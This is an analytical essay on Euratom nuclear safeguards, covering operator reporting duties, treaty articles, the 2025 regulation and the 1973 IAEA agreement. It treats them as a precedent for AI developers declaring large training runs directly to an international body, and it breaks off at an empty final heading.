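# Euratom safeguards as a precedent for operators declaring directly to a supranational body

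## Who reports to whom in nuclear safeguards, and why it matters for AI

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, reporting and inspection that an outside body uses to detect diversion of nuclear material from its declared or peaceful use. Almost every country accepts safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation. European Union member states are also subject to the older safeguards system of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom, or the Community), which six countries founded by treaty in 1957. The European Commission now runs Euratom's safeguards.

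In Euratom countries, an operator, meaning the person or undertaking legally responsible for setting up or running a nuclear installation, files its declarations and accounts directly with the European Commission. In most other countries, the operator files with a national authority, and the state then declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The figures are much the same under both arrangements, but the arrangements differ in who is legally accountable for the figures and how many bodies handle them before an inspector sees them. Anyone who wants AI developers to declare their largest training runs to an international body has to choose between the same two arrangements.

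### What safeguards check

The industrial steps that lead to nuclear power overlap with those that lead to a bomb. De Geer (1956), in *European organisation in the field of atomic energy*, a report to the assembly of the Council of Europe, called the two almost inseparable. A government therefore cannot simply license the peaceful half of the industry and ban the rest, but it can keep strict accounts of the material and inspect it. De Geer added that the danger grows with each stage of processing, since uranium ore is several plants and a good deal of time away from a weapon, while separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium can go into one immediately.

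The accounting is a kind of stocktaking. An operator works within a material balance area, a bounded area where it can measure all material that enters, leaves or stays. It logs each change and periodically measures what is physically there. The difference between that physical inventory and the quantity in the books is the "material unaccounted for". This is rarely zero, because instruments have errors and material clings to pipes, so inspectors check whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

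### The usual pattern: through the state

Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* traces the IAEA back to President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The agency's early safeguards mostly covered individual plants or fuel supplies. After France tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, governments came to want wider safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

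Each such state signs an agreement with the IAEA based on the Agency's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under the template, the state sets up a national system of accounting and control and makes sure that every material balance area has records. The operator measures the material, and the state reports inventory changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened and the material balance within 30 days of each physical inventory. IAEA inspectors then compare the reports with the records and take their own measurements to verify what the template calls the "findings of the State's system".

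The state stands between the Agency and the plant in other ways. It must consent to each inspector the Agency wants to send. It can keep especially sensitive design drawings on its own premises and have the inspectors read them there. If material may have gone missing, the state makes the special report. If the Agency's Board of Governors wants urgent action, it calls on the state to act. The operator owes its duties to its own government under national law.

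This is how treaties ordinarily work. Governments sign them and answer for what happens on their territory. The advantage is that nearly any state can accept this arrangement, since it gives no foreign body power over the state's companies. The drawback is that the Agency's reports come from the party it is checking, which is one reason the template requires independent measurements.

### Why Euratom's founders dealt with companies

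Euratom came out of the same negotiations as the European common market. In June 1955 the foreign ministers of Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands met at Messina and set up a committee of experts under the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak. The committee reported in April 1956, and after formal talks the six countries signed the Euratom treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957. It took effect on 1 January 1958.

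Euratom's safeguards were created for several reasons, one of which was the need for American fuel. Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, explains that the United States, then the leading supplier of fissile material, wanted its exports to stay in civil use and wrote inspection rights for itself into its agreements with individual countries. Euratom's six founding members regarded American inspectors in their plants as an intrusion on the Community's sovereignty. A credible control system of their own offered a way to get the fuel without American inspections, so Södersten judges that the main rationale was economic.

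Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, concludes that in the long run Euratom served more to keep West Germany a non-nuclear-weapon state than to integrate an industry. Chancellor Adenauer had already renounced the manufacture of atomic weapons on German soil, but the pledge had legal qualifications and Germany's neighbours wanted further assurance. Jean Monnet, the French official behind much of the plan, also insisted that any controls on German industry apply equally to the other members' industries.

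Trade was another reason for Euratom to deal directly with operators. The Spaak committee proposed that Euratom should have first option to buy the nuclear materials its members produced, and that users should buy only from Euratom. In de Geer's summary, control would reach every plant that sold material to Euratom or used material bought from it. As the supplier, and the owner of the most dangerous materials, Euratom would routinely deal with its customers. De Geer thought that pooling materials in this way would in any case require uniform accounts and on-the-spot inspection in all the enterprises concerned.

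Much of Euratom's original design was lost in the negotiations, but operators still had to report directly to Euratom. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, recounts how France refused to give up the option of a bomb and how Germany resisted common ownership and a purchasing monopoly. Ozga interprets direct reporting as a way to reduce national influence on how controls worked. This is plausible, because a safeguard against what a future German government might do should not rely on figures assembled by a German ministry. Direct reporting also spared West Germany the insult of a special regime, because French civil plants reported on the same terms.

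Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first Director General, objected that American support for Euratom undercut the idea of one worldwide control system. The United States believed that it had kept a check on the Europeans. The State Department's *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State* describes a "full and satisfactory reporting control system" that the United States had a right to verify. In practice, according to Ozga, Euratom limited American officials to discussions of technique at its headquarters and refused to let them visit to compare actual stocks with its records. By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not judge whether the system worked.

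### A rule that binds a company without a national law

Euratom could address companies because its regulations bind persons and enterprises as well as states. Mathijsen stressed this point in *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom*, which he wrote in the early 1960s while a legal adviser to the Community. A regulation becomes law in every member state on the day it enters into force, with no need for a national statute or ministerial order to carry it out. Lawyers call this direct applicability. A related term, direct effect, means that courts can apply a provision of Community law to private parties even where no national statute repeats it.

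The first such rule on nuclear declarations was the Euratom Commission's *Regulation No 2* (1959), which later writers cite as No 7. It required whoever was setting up or operating an installation to declare it. Where the owner was a foreign company, the duty fell on the local management. Existing installations had three months to comply, and new ones had to declare at least fifteen days before they started up or took in their first material. On an attached form, reactor operators gave the reactor's type, power, fuel, annual consumption and general plans, while operators of other plants described their processes and their methods of measuring material. These duties bound operators directly because the regulation's closing formula made it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States".

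The Community's first years offer a rough comparison of how much the legal form matters. In 1959 the Community also issued radiation protection standards, but as directives, which bind a state to a result and leave the state to legislate. Mathijsen reports that by June 1961 only Germany had enacted the necessary provisions. Under the safeguards regulations, installations had been reporting monthly since June 1959. The comparison is imperfect because protecting workers from radiation takes much more legislation than making a few dozen plants fill in a form, but two years is still a long time to wait for a first declaration.

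Ozga notes that in the early years some enterprises filed late or incomplete reports, and some filed nothing, even though the law applied to them directly. The Commission can impose sanctions on a company directly, but it has no police, so it relies on national authorities to get inspectors through a locked gate or to carry out an order to surrender material.

### Articles 77, 78 and 79

Three articles of the treaty set up the reporting relationship. The current wording is in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016).

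Article 77 requires the Commission to "satisfy itself" that ores, source materials and special fissile materials in the member states are not diverted from "their intended uses as declared by the users". (Source materials are essentially natural or depleted uranium and thorium; special fissile materials are plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.) The Commission must also make sure users respect the Community's supply rules and any safeguards promises the Community has made to other countries or international organisations.

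Article 78 requires anyone who sets up or operates an installation to declare its "basic technical characteristics" to the Commission, as far as the Commission needs them for its task under Article 77. These are the installation's purpose, layout and material flows. The requirement also applies to companies that a state owns outright. The Commission must also approve the techniques used to chemically process used fuel, which separates out plutonium.

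Article 79 says the Commission must require operators to keep and produce records that allow it to account for the material they use, produce or transport. The Commission sets out the details in a regulation that the Council, where the national governments sit, must approve, so governments have a say over the rules but not over individual returns. Operators must also notify their national authorities of what they have communicated to the Commission. Under the IAEA template, by contrast, the state does the reporting. Södersten describes the role that the 2005 version of the regulation left to national authorities as simply to be informed and consulted. Germany and Spain have no separate safeguards authority, while Sweden and Finland chose to keep theirs.

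The phrase "as declared by the users" means that Euratom checks something different from what the IAEA checks. Mathijsen called the Euratom system a "conformity-control", in which the Commission compares what a user does with what that user said it would do. The IAEA checks the state's promise, and aims to detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities of material from peaceful activities to explosives or "purposes unknown".

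If a laboratory declares a batch of uranium as reactor fuel and then makes an industrial alloy out of it, the departure from declared use is enough to concern Euratom, even though nobody is building a bomb. The IAEA would also care, because the state should have agreed with it beforehand on ending safeguards for that material, but its underlying concern would be whether the missing uranium was on its way to a weapon. A French plant that openly produces for the French weapons programme diverts nothing in Euratom's sense, because the treaty doesn't ban nuclear weapons and Article 84 forbids the Commission to discriminate according to the intended use. Article 84 also exempts material from safeguards entirely once its special processing for defence has begun. In the early 1960s, France and the Commission fought bitterly over where that point lies. The Commission wanted to inspect everything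 short of actual weapons manufacture, France claimed the exemption for the whole military production chain, and Ozga's account leaves little doubt that France prevailed.

So each system naturally takes reports from the party whose statement it checks, whether that statement is a user's declaration or a state's promise.

### The question for AI

A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's parameters, and its size is often given in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic. Suppose governments agree that every run above a certain size must be declared internationally. The developer knows the details to be declared: how many chips, for how long, and for what kind of model. If the developer files the declaration directly, the international body gets a first-hand account, can question the people who wrote it, and can use one form everywhere. But states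 would have to let an outside institution impose duties on their companies, and the companies would have to trust that institution with details their competitors want.

If governments file declarations instead of companies, no state gives up authority over its own firms, and most of the world's nuclear practice can serve as a model. A ministry can also correct mistakes before a declaration leaves the country. But it can also delay the declaration or leave out details, and it has a motive to do so if it regards the developer as a national asset. The choice of filer depends largely on the declaration's purpose. The company is the natural filer if the purpose is to check whether it trained what it said it would, and the state is if the purpose is to check whether it kept to an agreed ceiling on computation. A treaty might well include both kinds of declaration, and the Euratom countries already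 have both, since a 1973 agreement connects the Commission's system to the IAEA's.

The Euratom precedent can inform this choice by showing that direct reporting is feasible, which is not obvious in advance. Sovereign states, including one that was building a bomb at the time, let a common institution collect monthly accounts from their companies. The precedent also gives some idea of the work involved. Södersten counts 161 Euratom inspectors and 1,234 inspections in 2014. Finally, it shows which conditions were present when the arrangement took hold, including a common court, a treaty that already bound companies in other matters, and a foreign supplier that wanted assurances.

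Euratom's record is much weaker evidence that direct reporting prevents misuse. In *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, Kilb (2015) attributes the absence of any known major diversion since 1958 to the Commission's legal powers. But Kilb was writing from within Euratom, and the record would look the same if hardly anyone in these countries had wanted to divert material. Iraq, where reporting went through the state, ran a weapons programme before 1991 mainly with material and sites that it never declared. Requiring operators to report directly would not obviously have exposed a programme that the government itself was hiding.

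Two further differences limit the analogy. First, an inspector can weigh plutonium years after an operator has declared it, whereas a finished training run leaves a model and whatever logs the developer kept. Second, Euratom had to reassure France about Germany, and although their rivalry was real, both countries were under American protection. Euratom did nothing to reassure the Soviet Union, which had no access to its inspections and, on Ozga's account, grew more suspicious because of it.

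## A fuel plant's reporting year under the 2025 regulation

*Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards*, which entered into force on 6 July 2025, now sets out what operators must declare. It replaced a 2005 regulation, which had replaced one from 1976, and the rules date back to the declaration form of 1959.

This section follows a hypothetical fuel plant through the rules. A private company runs the plant in a member state other than France, and it does no military work. It makes fuel for power reactors from low-enriched uranium, in which the fissile isotope uranium-235 makes up 4 percent of the metal instead of the natural 0.7 percent. This uranium would need much more enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. But the plant handles hundreds of tonnes a year, so even a tiny percentage error in its records amounts to many kilograms.

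### Before the first uranium arrives

The company must send its first declaration, a preliminary one, to the Commission and its own government as soon as its engineers have settled the plant's main design options. It adds the owner, location, purpose and capacity as it settles them, and at the latest when it first applies for a construction licence. It may also send drawings showing where the uranium will move and be stored.

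Specialists call planning for safeguards at the design stage "safeguards by design". Leaving room in a drawing for a camera or a weighing point costs much less than cutting into a finished wall. Abravito's *Newcleo submits its SMR design to Euratom for safeguards assessment* describes an early submission under the new rule by Newcleo, a French-based developer of a small lead-cooled reactor.

The full declaration of basic technical characteristics is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The company fills in an electronic questionnaire for its type of installation. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018), written when British plants still reported to Euratom, describes the declaration as covering both the plant's operations and its methods of accounting for material. Inspectors need to know the accounting methods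 to judge any later discrepancy, because a shortfall of 30 kg could be measurement error in a plant with poor scales but is less likely to be in one with excellent scales. The reactor questionnaire, for instance, asks for the location, equipment and accuracy of each measurement point and how often staff calibrate the instruments.

The Commission's inspectors have six months to send their first observations. If a company expects its first cylinder of uranium on 1 October, it must submit its declaration by 15 March. If it waits until that day, it may hear nothing until mid-September, so it has good reason to talk to the inspectors earlier.

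The Commission then adapts the general rules to the plant in a formal decision addressed to the company, called the particular safeguard provisions. It consults the company and the member state first. The decision divides the plant into material balance areas and fixes the points where staff measure the uranium. It also sets out how they keep records, how often they take stock, and what seals and cameras the Commission may use by arrangement with the company. If the Commission needs special services from the plant, it reimburses the cost under a prior agreement, without profit for the company.

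These provisions take precedence over the general regulation, so a plant whose stock hardly moves may report quarterly or yearly instead of monthly, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005). A plant without particular provisions follows the general rules. The Commission has promised only to "strive" to have the provisions ready before a plant starts up. One cause of delay, according to the Council of the European Union's *Statement by the Council and the Commission* (2025), is that many plants also have a similar document agreed with the IAEA, and the Commission regards an up-to-date version of it as important when deciding on its own provisions.

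The company must keep the declaration accurate after the plant opens. If it decides to change the layout in a way that affects access to the uranium, it must tell the Commission immediately, and at least 20 days before work starts. It must report most smaller changes no later than 30 days after the work is complete.

### Monthly reports and the yearly count

By 15 November each year, the company sends the Commission an outline of its activities for the next year, including provisional dates for taking inventory. Inspectors plan their visits around these dates.

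For each material balance area, the company sends the Commission a monthly inventory change report within 15 days of the month's end. The report lists every receipt, shipment, discard and other change that happened or came to light during the month. It gives both the total uranium and the weight of the fissile isotopes, in grams. If nothing changed, the company still files a report carrying the old balance forward, so a missing report is always a fault.

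The reporting rules allow some flexibility. The European Commission's 2005 guidelines give the example of an operator that sends a few grams to its laboratory every day for analysis. If the laboratory is in a separate material balance area, each sample is technically a shipment, but the operator can enter the month's samples as one shipment of thirty items, with a comment, if the particular provisions allow it. Operators report what they know on the day and correct it later if necessary. If the Commission asks for an explanation, they normally have three weeks to provide it.

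In its reports, the company also uses codes to mark uranium whose use is subject to promises the Community has made to a foreign supplier. The company can usually mix this uranium with other uranium, as long as it applies the code in proportion to everything that results. If 40 percent of a blend carries a code, so does 40 percent of the fuel, the waste and the losses.

The plant measures all the nuclear material it holds once every calendar year, and never more than 14 months after the previous count. It sends the Commission its programme for this work at least 40 days ahead, so the programme for a count on 20 June is due by 11 May. The company must then send two documents by 20 July, 30 days after the count: a list of every batch on hand, and the material balance report, which compares that list with the accounting records.

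A mid-month count also splits the monthly report in two, with one part up to the day of the count and another for the rest of the month. According to the European Commission's guidelines, this solved a problem with the earlier rules. Stock lists were sometimes sent to the IAEA before the month's changes were, and the IAEA's system returned error warnings because the account did not yet balance.

The following figures for the plant's year are an invented illustration, and they assume that all the uranium is at 4 percent.

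| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---:|
| Physical inventory at the start | 50,000 |
| Received | + 400,000 |
| Shipped | − 395,000 |
| Discarded | − 200 |
| Book inventory at the end | 54,800 |
| Physical inventory at the end, as measured | 54,770 |
| Material unaccounted for | 30 |

The book inventory is what the plant had, plus what came in, minus what went out. The physical inventory is what the staff find in the plant by counting and measuring. Finished fuel rods mostly need only to be counted. Powder and scrap in the process lines are harder, because the staff must weigh containers, analyse samples in the laboratory and in places estimate. The two figures differ by 30 kg, and the company must report that difference even if it does not know where the uranium is.

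### When a shortfall is worth worrying about

The missing 30 kilograms of uranium is 0.055 percent of the stock on the books and less than 0.01 percent of what the plant received during the year. Whether that amount is suspicious depends on how well the plant can measure its uranium.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that each of the four large totals has a measurement uncertainty of 0.05 percent and that the errors are independent of each other. The uncertainty is then 25 kg on the opening stock, 200 kg on receipts, 197.5 kg on shipments and about 27 kg on the closing stock. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares:

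√(25² + 200² + 197.5² + 27.4²) ≈ 284 kg

A shortfall of 30 kg is only about a tenth of this, so it gives no reason for suspicion. The small entry for discards could explain most of it alone, since waste is hard to measure and a 10% error in the 200 kg would account for 20 kg.

By the same calculation, someone who took 100 kg over the year would also leave a gap well inside the expected error. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the receipts and shipments, so it grows with the amount of uranium that passes through between counts. If the plant took stock every month instead of every year, the uncertainty of each balance would fall to about 44 kg on the same assumptions, but the plant would have to interrupt production twelve times a year. Because accounting can miss a loss of this size, inspectors also rely on seals and cameras, which do not depend on weighing accuracy.

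Random errors should produce a small surplus in some years and a small shortfall in others. If the plant were 30 kg short every year for ten years, an inspector would ask whether a scale was reading wrongly or someone was taking uranium. The company must therefore record its estimates of both random and systematic errors, the results of its quality control, and the steps it took to resolve discrepancies. Its measurement system must meet the latest international standards or match them in quality. In its guidelines, the European Commission refers operators to target values published under the IAEA's auspices and expects older plants to meet them too.

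Weight is in any case a crude measure of danger, because a tonne of reactor fuel is much further from a bomb than a tonne of highly enriched uranium. The regulation therefore also uses a unit called the effective kilogram. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 1 percent or more counts at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, written as a fraction. The stock on the plant's books comes to

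54,800 × 0.04² = 54,800 × 0.0016 = 87.68 effective kilograms.

On this scale, one kilogram of plutonium counts the same as about 1.2 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, 625 kg of the plant's uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium. The missing 30 kg is about 0.05 of an effective kilogram. The formula is a rule of thumb and doesn't measure how long it would take to build a weapon, but it lets the Commission set a single threshold for very different materials.

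### Exports and losses

The plant must give the Commission advance notice of any export above one effective kilogram, which is 625 kg of its fuel. If it sells more than that to a reactor in Switzerland, it must give notice after signing the contract and at least 8 working days before packing the fuel. The threshold also applies to the total sent to one country over any twelve months, so the plant cannot avoid giving notice by sending many small consignments. Because the deadline depends on the packing date rather than the departure date, inspectors have time to measure and seal the fuel while they can still reach it. If the original supplier country has a right of consent, the plant must also wait until the Commission confirms that the consent has arrived.

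A sale to Finland needs no such notice and appears in the monthly report, but a sale to France needs one because the fuel passes from a state without nuclear weapons to one that has them. The same threshold applies to uranium arriving from France or from outside the Community, and the notice must reach the Commission at least 5 working days before the plant unpacks it.

If an unusual incident leads the company to think that it has or may have lost uranium, it must send the Commission a special report as soon as it becomes aware of this, without waiting for the monthly report. It must do the same if something unexpected makes theft possible, such as an accident that breaks open the wall of a store, even if nothing is missing. It must also send a special report if a shipment disappears or arrives very late.

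This rule does not cover the ordinary 30 kg shortfall, which comes from the yearly count rather than a particular incident. It would cover a single missing drum, even one holding only 20 kg. Even if the company does not yet know why the drum is missing, it has to report what it knows and send the explanation later. The state would make this report under the IAEA's template, but here the company has to, in effect, report itself. The Commission can punish the company directly for failing in its duties, as it did the German fuel maker ANF Lingen in 1990.

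### How the Commission checks the figures

The UK government's fact sheet describes several layers of checking. A database first checks automatically whether each of a company's reports is on time, in the right format and consistent with the rest of the data. This catches typing errors and missing entries, but a carefully falsified report would pass.

The next automated check, called transit matching, is harder to evade. The Commission's system pairs each declared shipment inside the EU with a declared receipt. Suppose an enrichment company in the Netherlands declares that it shipped a cylinder holding 1,500.0 kg of uranium, and the fuel plant declares that it received 1,499.4 kg. The 0.6 kg is the "shipper/receiver difference", and it probably reflects slightly different instruments. If the plant never declared the cylinder at all, the Dutch company's shipment would have no matching receipt.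 The two companies measure separately and usually have no shared reason to invent the same number. Direct reporting helps because both accounts reach the same office in the same format, without first passing from one ministry to another.

Matching shipments against receipts cannot detect every diversion. Two companies could collude, or someone could remove uranium from the process line after the plant has booked the cylinder correctly, and the shipment and receipt would still agree. Inspectors must go to the plant to detect such a removal. There they trace an entry in the declaration back through the company's ledger to the original operating record, such as a weighing result or a delivery order, and from there to a measurement point in the plant's technical description. They also verify the stock with fixed and portable instruments, samples, seals and cameras. At smaller sites with less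 sensitive material, they use simpler methods.

Commission staff evaluate the yearly balance separately. *Ensuring Solid, Transparent and Scientifically Sound Material Balance Evaluation (MBE) Practice* (Klumpp, Bencardino and colleagues, 2014) describes how they adapt the evaluation to each plant, combine it with audit methods, and then discuss the results fully with the operator. *Verification of the Correctness and Completeness of Nuclear Operators' Declarations by EURATOM* (Meylemans, Koutsoyannopoulos and colleagues, 2014) adds that the Commission audits the operators' measurement systems and checks their declarations before it forwards data to the IAEA. All of these writers worked for the Commission, so their accounts are good evidence of what the procedure is, but weaker evidence of how well it works.

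All of this depends on inspectors having access. Article 81 of the treaty (EUR-Lex text) gives them access "at all times" to all places, all data, and everyone whose job involves the material or equipment under safeguards, as far as their task requires. The Commission must consult a country's government before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before that inspector's later visits. The government may send officials along, provided they do not delay or obstruct the inspector. The IAEA's template, by contrast, requires the state's consent to each inspector.

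If the company turns the inspectors away, the Commission must ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice to order the inspection, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue a written order itself and submit it to the President for approval afterwards. In both cases, the national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

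Three days is fast for a court, and probably fast enough for low-enriched uranium, since anyone who removed it would still have to enrich it further. But the limit applies only to the President's decision. Article 81 sets no deadline for the national authorities, so a government that sided with its company could still delay, although it would be openly disobeying a court order or a binding decision.

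### What remains for the national government

The national government has a modest role. It learns what the company has declared through the notifications that Article 79 requires, but the company does not need its approval to make the declaration. The government also receives the preliminary design declaration and a copy of the Commission's notification of the plant's particular provisions. It has a say in those provisions before the Commission adopts them and can ask for a revision later.

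The regulation divides responsibility more finely for descriptions of nuclear sites. An additional agreement with the IAEA, in force since 2004, requires these descriptions to cover the whole site, including buildings with no uranium in them. The state appoints a representative for each site, who gathers the information, sends it to the Commission and updates it by 1 April every year. Operators remain responsible for the accuracy of what the representative sends about their installations, and the state is responsible for the buildings that have nothing to do with nuclear material.

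The state can take over filing for very small holders. A university laboratory or a hospital may own only a few hundred grams of uranium or thorium, and teaching every such holder to file monthly accounts would take more work than the information justifies. Article 37 allows a national authority to ask the Commission to treat a group of them as one location if their combined stock is no more than one effective kilogram. The authority then submits the declarations and reports for the whole group. It must ensure that each holder takes inventory, and it must list each holder's stock separately so that the Commission can see who holds what.

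So the Euratom system already includes some reporting through the state, where the amounts are small and there are many holders. A fuel plant with almost 88 effective kilograms holds too much material to qualify for it.

### Foreign owners, trade secrets and military material

If a parent company outside the Community controls the plant, Article 41 places all the duties on the plant's local management, as the 1959 rule did. Someone on site must therefore always file the reports, and the Commission does not have to pursue a head office in a country where Community law does not apply.

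Under Article 40, the Commission's own security rules protect the information that companies submit. The regulation's preamble adds that the Commission should make "every effort" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Protection for the most sensitive design details is more convincing, because the Commission's 2005 guidelines continued an older practice of leaving such information at the plant under a safeguards seal. Inspectors can consult it there, so the company does not have to send it anywhere.

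The reporting rules do not cover French plants or materials assigned to defence. Article 39 of the regulation applies the treaty's defence exclusion to France, the only member state with nuclear weapons since the United Kingdom left. France agrees the procedures with the Commission for plants or materials that it might assign to defence later. A French plant that handles both civil and military material must still account for the civil part, but it can leave out some details of the installation for reasons of national security.

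### What was wrong with the 2005 rules

The European Commission reviewed the 2005 regulation in 2022 and described the results in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), which accompanied its proposal for new rules. The review found that operators and the Commission had applied the regulation successfully, but that it had gradually become less effective because the industry and its technology had changed.

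Most of the specific problems concerned installations that there had been little reason to consider when the 2005 rules were written. Several countries were planning deep repositories for used fuel, where nobody can recount the material once it is sealed in rock. Companies were designing new types of reactor. Older plants were closing, and dismantling a contaminated plant turns up uranium that the books may not show, in places such as pipes and filters. The review also concluded that the rules took too little account of how dangerous a material was, handled small holders poorly, and made too little use of electronic reporting.

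The new regulation has separate questionnaires for repositories and for the plants that seal used fuel into containers. It introduces the early design declaration and requires monthly updates while dismantling changes a plant's declared characteristics. Small holders who qualify can file once a year instead of monthly if their stock does not change. But the European Commission's memorandum shows that the revision changed little in the basic accounts. The article on accounting records stayed the same, and the one on monthly reports needed only a new definition of "operator". The 2005 guidelines had likewise told operators to keep the same system of records as under the 1976 regulation, so the bookkeeping is still similar to that of the late 1970s, although the software has changed.

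The Commission also proposed making companies report transfers of certain equipment, technology and non-nuclear materials covered by agreements with foreign suppliers. But the regulation that the Council of the European Union approved in February 2025 covers only nuclear material, as its preamble expressly states. Plants have used the new technical questionnaires since 16 December 2025, but they can keep the old formats for their monthly and yearly reports until 16 October 2028. Under a statement by the Council, the 2005 guidelines remain in use until the Commission replaces them. These guidelines are not binding, but an operator that follows them can assume that it complies with the rules they cover.

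There is little evidence of what operators think of the burden. For the review, 85 operators and 23 national authorities from 26 member states gave their opinions, which the European Commission's memorandum summarises as "generally in line" with its own. The Commission inspects these operators, and its summary does not separate their views from those of the authorities. The Commission judged the old system efficient, with some room to reduce paperwork. It carried out no impact assessment or public consultation on the revision, citing the sensitivity of the information and the technical nature of the rules. Its forecast of a lighter burden therefore lacked the cost estimates that an impact assessment normally provides.

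When it announced the new rules, the European Commission (2025) said they would lighten the burden on users of small amounts of nuclear material, but these users can also no longer ask to be excused from electronic filing. The imagined fuel plant gains very little. Its monthly report is due on the same terms as before, and it must now give inspectors an electronic list of its stock when they have good reason to ask for one. A company building such a plant today must also start declaring earlier.

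## How operators' reports reach the IAEA under the 1973 agreement

The IAEA also uses the monthly report that the fuel plant sends to the Commission. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every party without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards. Five of Euratom's six members were joining as states without nuclear weapons (France was not joining), and their plants had already been reporting to Euratom for most of a decade. The IAEA could replace Euratom's inspectors, work alongside them or accept their findings.

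The governments signed the agreement in 1973, and it took effect in 1977. Under it, operators kept reporting to the Commission, and the Commission began reporting to the IAEA in Vienna.

### The charge of self-inspection

The dispute over Euratom inspecting itself began before the treaty. In 1958 the United States agreed to help the Euratom countries build 1,000 megawatts of nuclear power plants by the end of 1963, and to let Euratom do the inspecting. According to Fischer, Sterling Cole, the IAEA's Director General, sent angry telegrams to Washington. Robert McKinney, the American on the IAEA's Board of Governors, warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, agreed with Cole. He objected to giving Euratom a right of self-inspection, and thought other regions might set up atomic organisations to keep international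 inspectors out.

President Eisenhower and the State Department overruled them, caring more about tying West Germany into Western Europe. Euratom also had a working safeguards system, and the IAEA did not. In Fischer's view, the most serious consequence was that the Soviet Union lost any oversight of the West German nuclear industry. It therefore had no reason to help develop the IAEA's safeguards, and sided with critics of those safeguards until 1963.

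"Self-inspection" is a slightly unfair name for what Euratom did, because its inspectors worked for neither the plant nor the plant's government, and France had good reason to want German plants watched closely. But governments outside Euratom had to rely on Euratom's own account of the results. The Soviet Union could not rule out that the member states would one day agree to overlook something, and stricter inspections within Euratom would not have removed that doubt.

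### The members' case

The Euratom countries did not want two sets of inspectors asking the same plant for the same figures, and they also had commercial worries. According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, most of the non-nuclear countries feared falling behind the nuclear powers, whose civil industries escaped inspection and could profit from military work. They also thought international inspectors might steal industrial secrets. Euratom's non-nuclear members, with the Commission's support, demanded that the IAEA treat the Community's safeguards as equal to its own.

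They also saw the arrangement as discriminatory. Ozga quotes Jean Monnet complaining in 1956 that it was "intolerable" for Europe to be under control while the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and Britain were not. A Euratom official told the Americans in 1958 that IAEA inspection would bring in Eastern European neighbours whom neither of them trusted. West Germany and Italy had another reason for reluctance. Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, recalls that they were unsure whether they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday.

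The complaint about discrimination was fair, since the Soviet Union demanded IAEA inspections in West Germany while refusing them at its own civil plants. But it was an objection to the treaty's two classes of state, and did not show that Euratom's inspectors could do the IAEA's job. The members also argued from distrust, but if West Germany could not accept a Soviet inspector, the Soviet Union could hardly be expected to rely on inspectors who all came from West Germany's partners. The members' best argument was duplication, because Euratom and the IAEA could reduce it without either giving up its own checks.

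### Bookkeepers and outside accountants

Bunn, who helped negotiate the treaty's safeguards article for the United States, credits the deputy director of the US arms control agency with the idea behind the eventual settlement. The idea was that Euratom's inspectors would be like a company's own bookkeepers, and the IAEA's like outside accountants who periodically check the books. Hughes (1967) reported in *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* that the Euratom governments could not agree on this and that the Soviet Union wanted the article to name only the IAEA. At one point the Americans submitted a draft treaty with no inspection article.

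Bunn and a colleague then worked out a text in Geneva with two Soviet diplomats, although neither side had permission to change its position. Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation had suggested that countries could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". Each delegation cabled the text home as the other side's draft. A US State Department history of the 1967 talks shows that the Soviets still refused to mention Euratom, but understood that it could sign an agreement with the IAEA for its members. The final treaty uses Timerbaev's phrase and does not name Euratom.

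Euratom's non-nuclear members signed the treaty but delayed ratifying it until they knew what inspections they would have to accept. This gave them a strong bargaining position when an IAEA committee met in 1970 to write the template for safeguards agreements. According to Fischer, they won a rule that confines routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in each plant. But the United States and the Soviet Union insisted that the IAEA be able to take its own measurements, and they prevailed.

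In the talks on their own agreement, Euratom's ministers apparently told their negotiators to propose that Euratom apply the safeguards the treaty required and the IAEA only make spot checks on Euratom. The IAEA refused because the treaty gave no basis for this. Under the compromise, both bodies apply safeguards, Euratom's inspectors spend more days at each plant than the IAEA's, and a protocol coordinates their work.

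The parties signed the agreement on 5 April 1973. Euratom's five original non-nuclear members ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty together on 2 May 1975, and the agreement took effect on 21 February 1977. The detailed arrangements for some important plants were not settled until March 1979, almost eleven years after the treaty opened for signature.

Strauss's worry about imitators was partly justified. Japan also delayed ratification and obtained an agreement much like Euratom's, but it would benefit from the special protocol only if it built a national system as technically effective and functionally independent as Euratom's. Fischer, who was a senior IAEA official at the time, says that the Agency's negotiators defended both sets of special terms on purely technical and organisational grounds. He calls this a "convenient fiction", because the terms were needed to get Germany and Japan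 to ratify. The settlement therefore partly reflects bargaining power, and another region with less leverage might not get the same terms.

### Who promises and who reports

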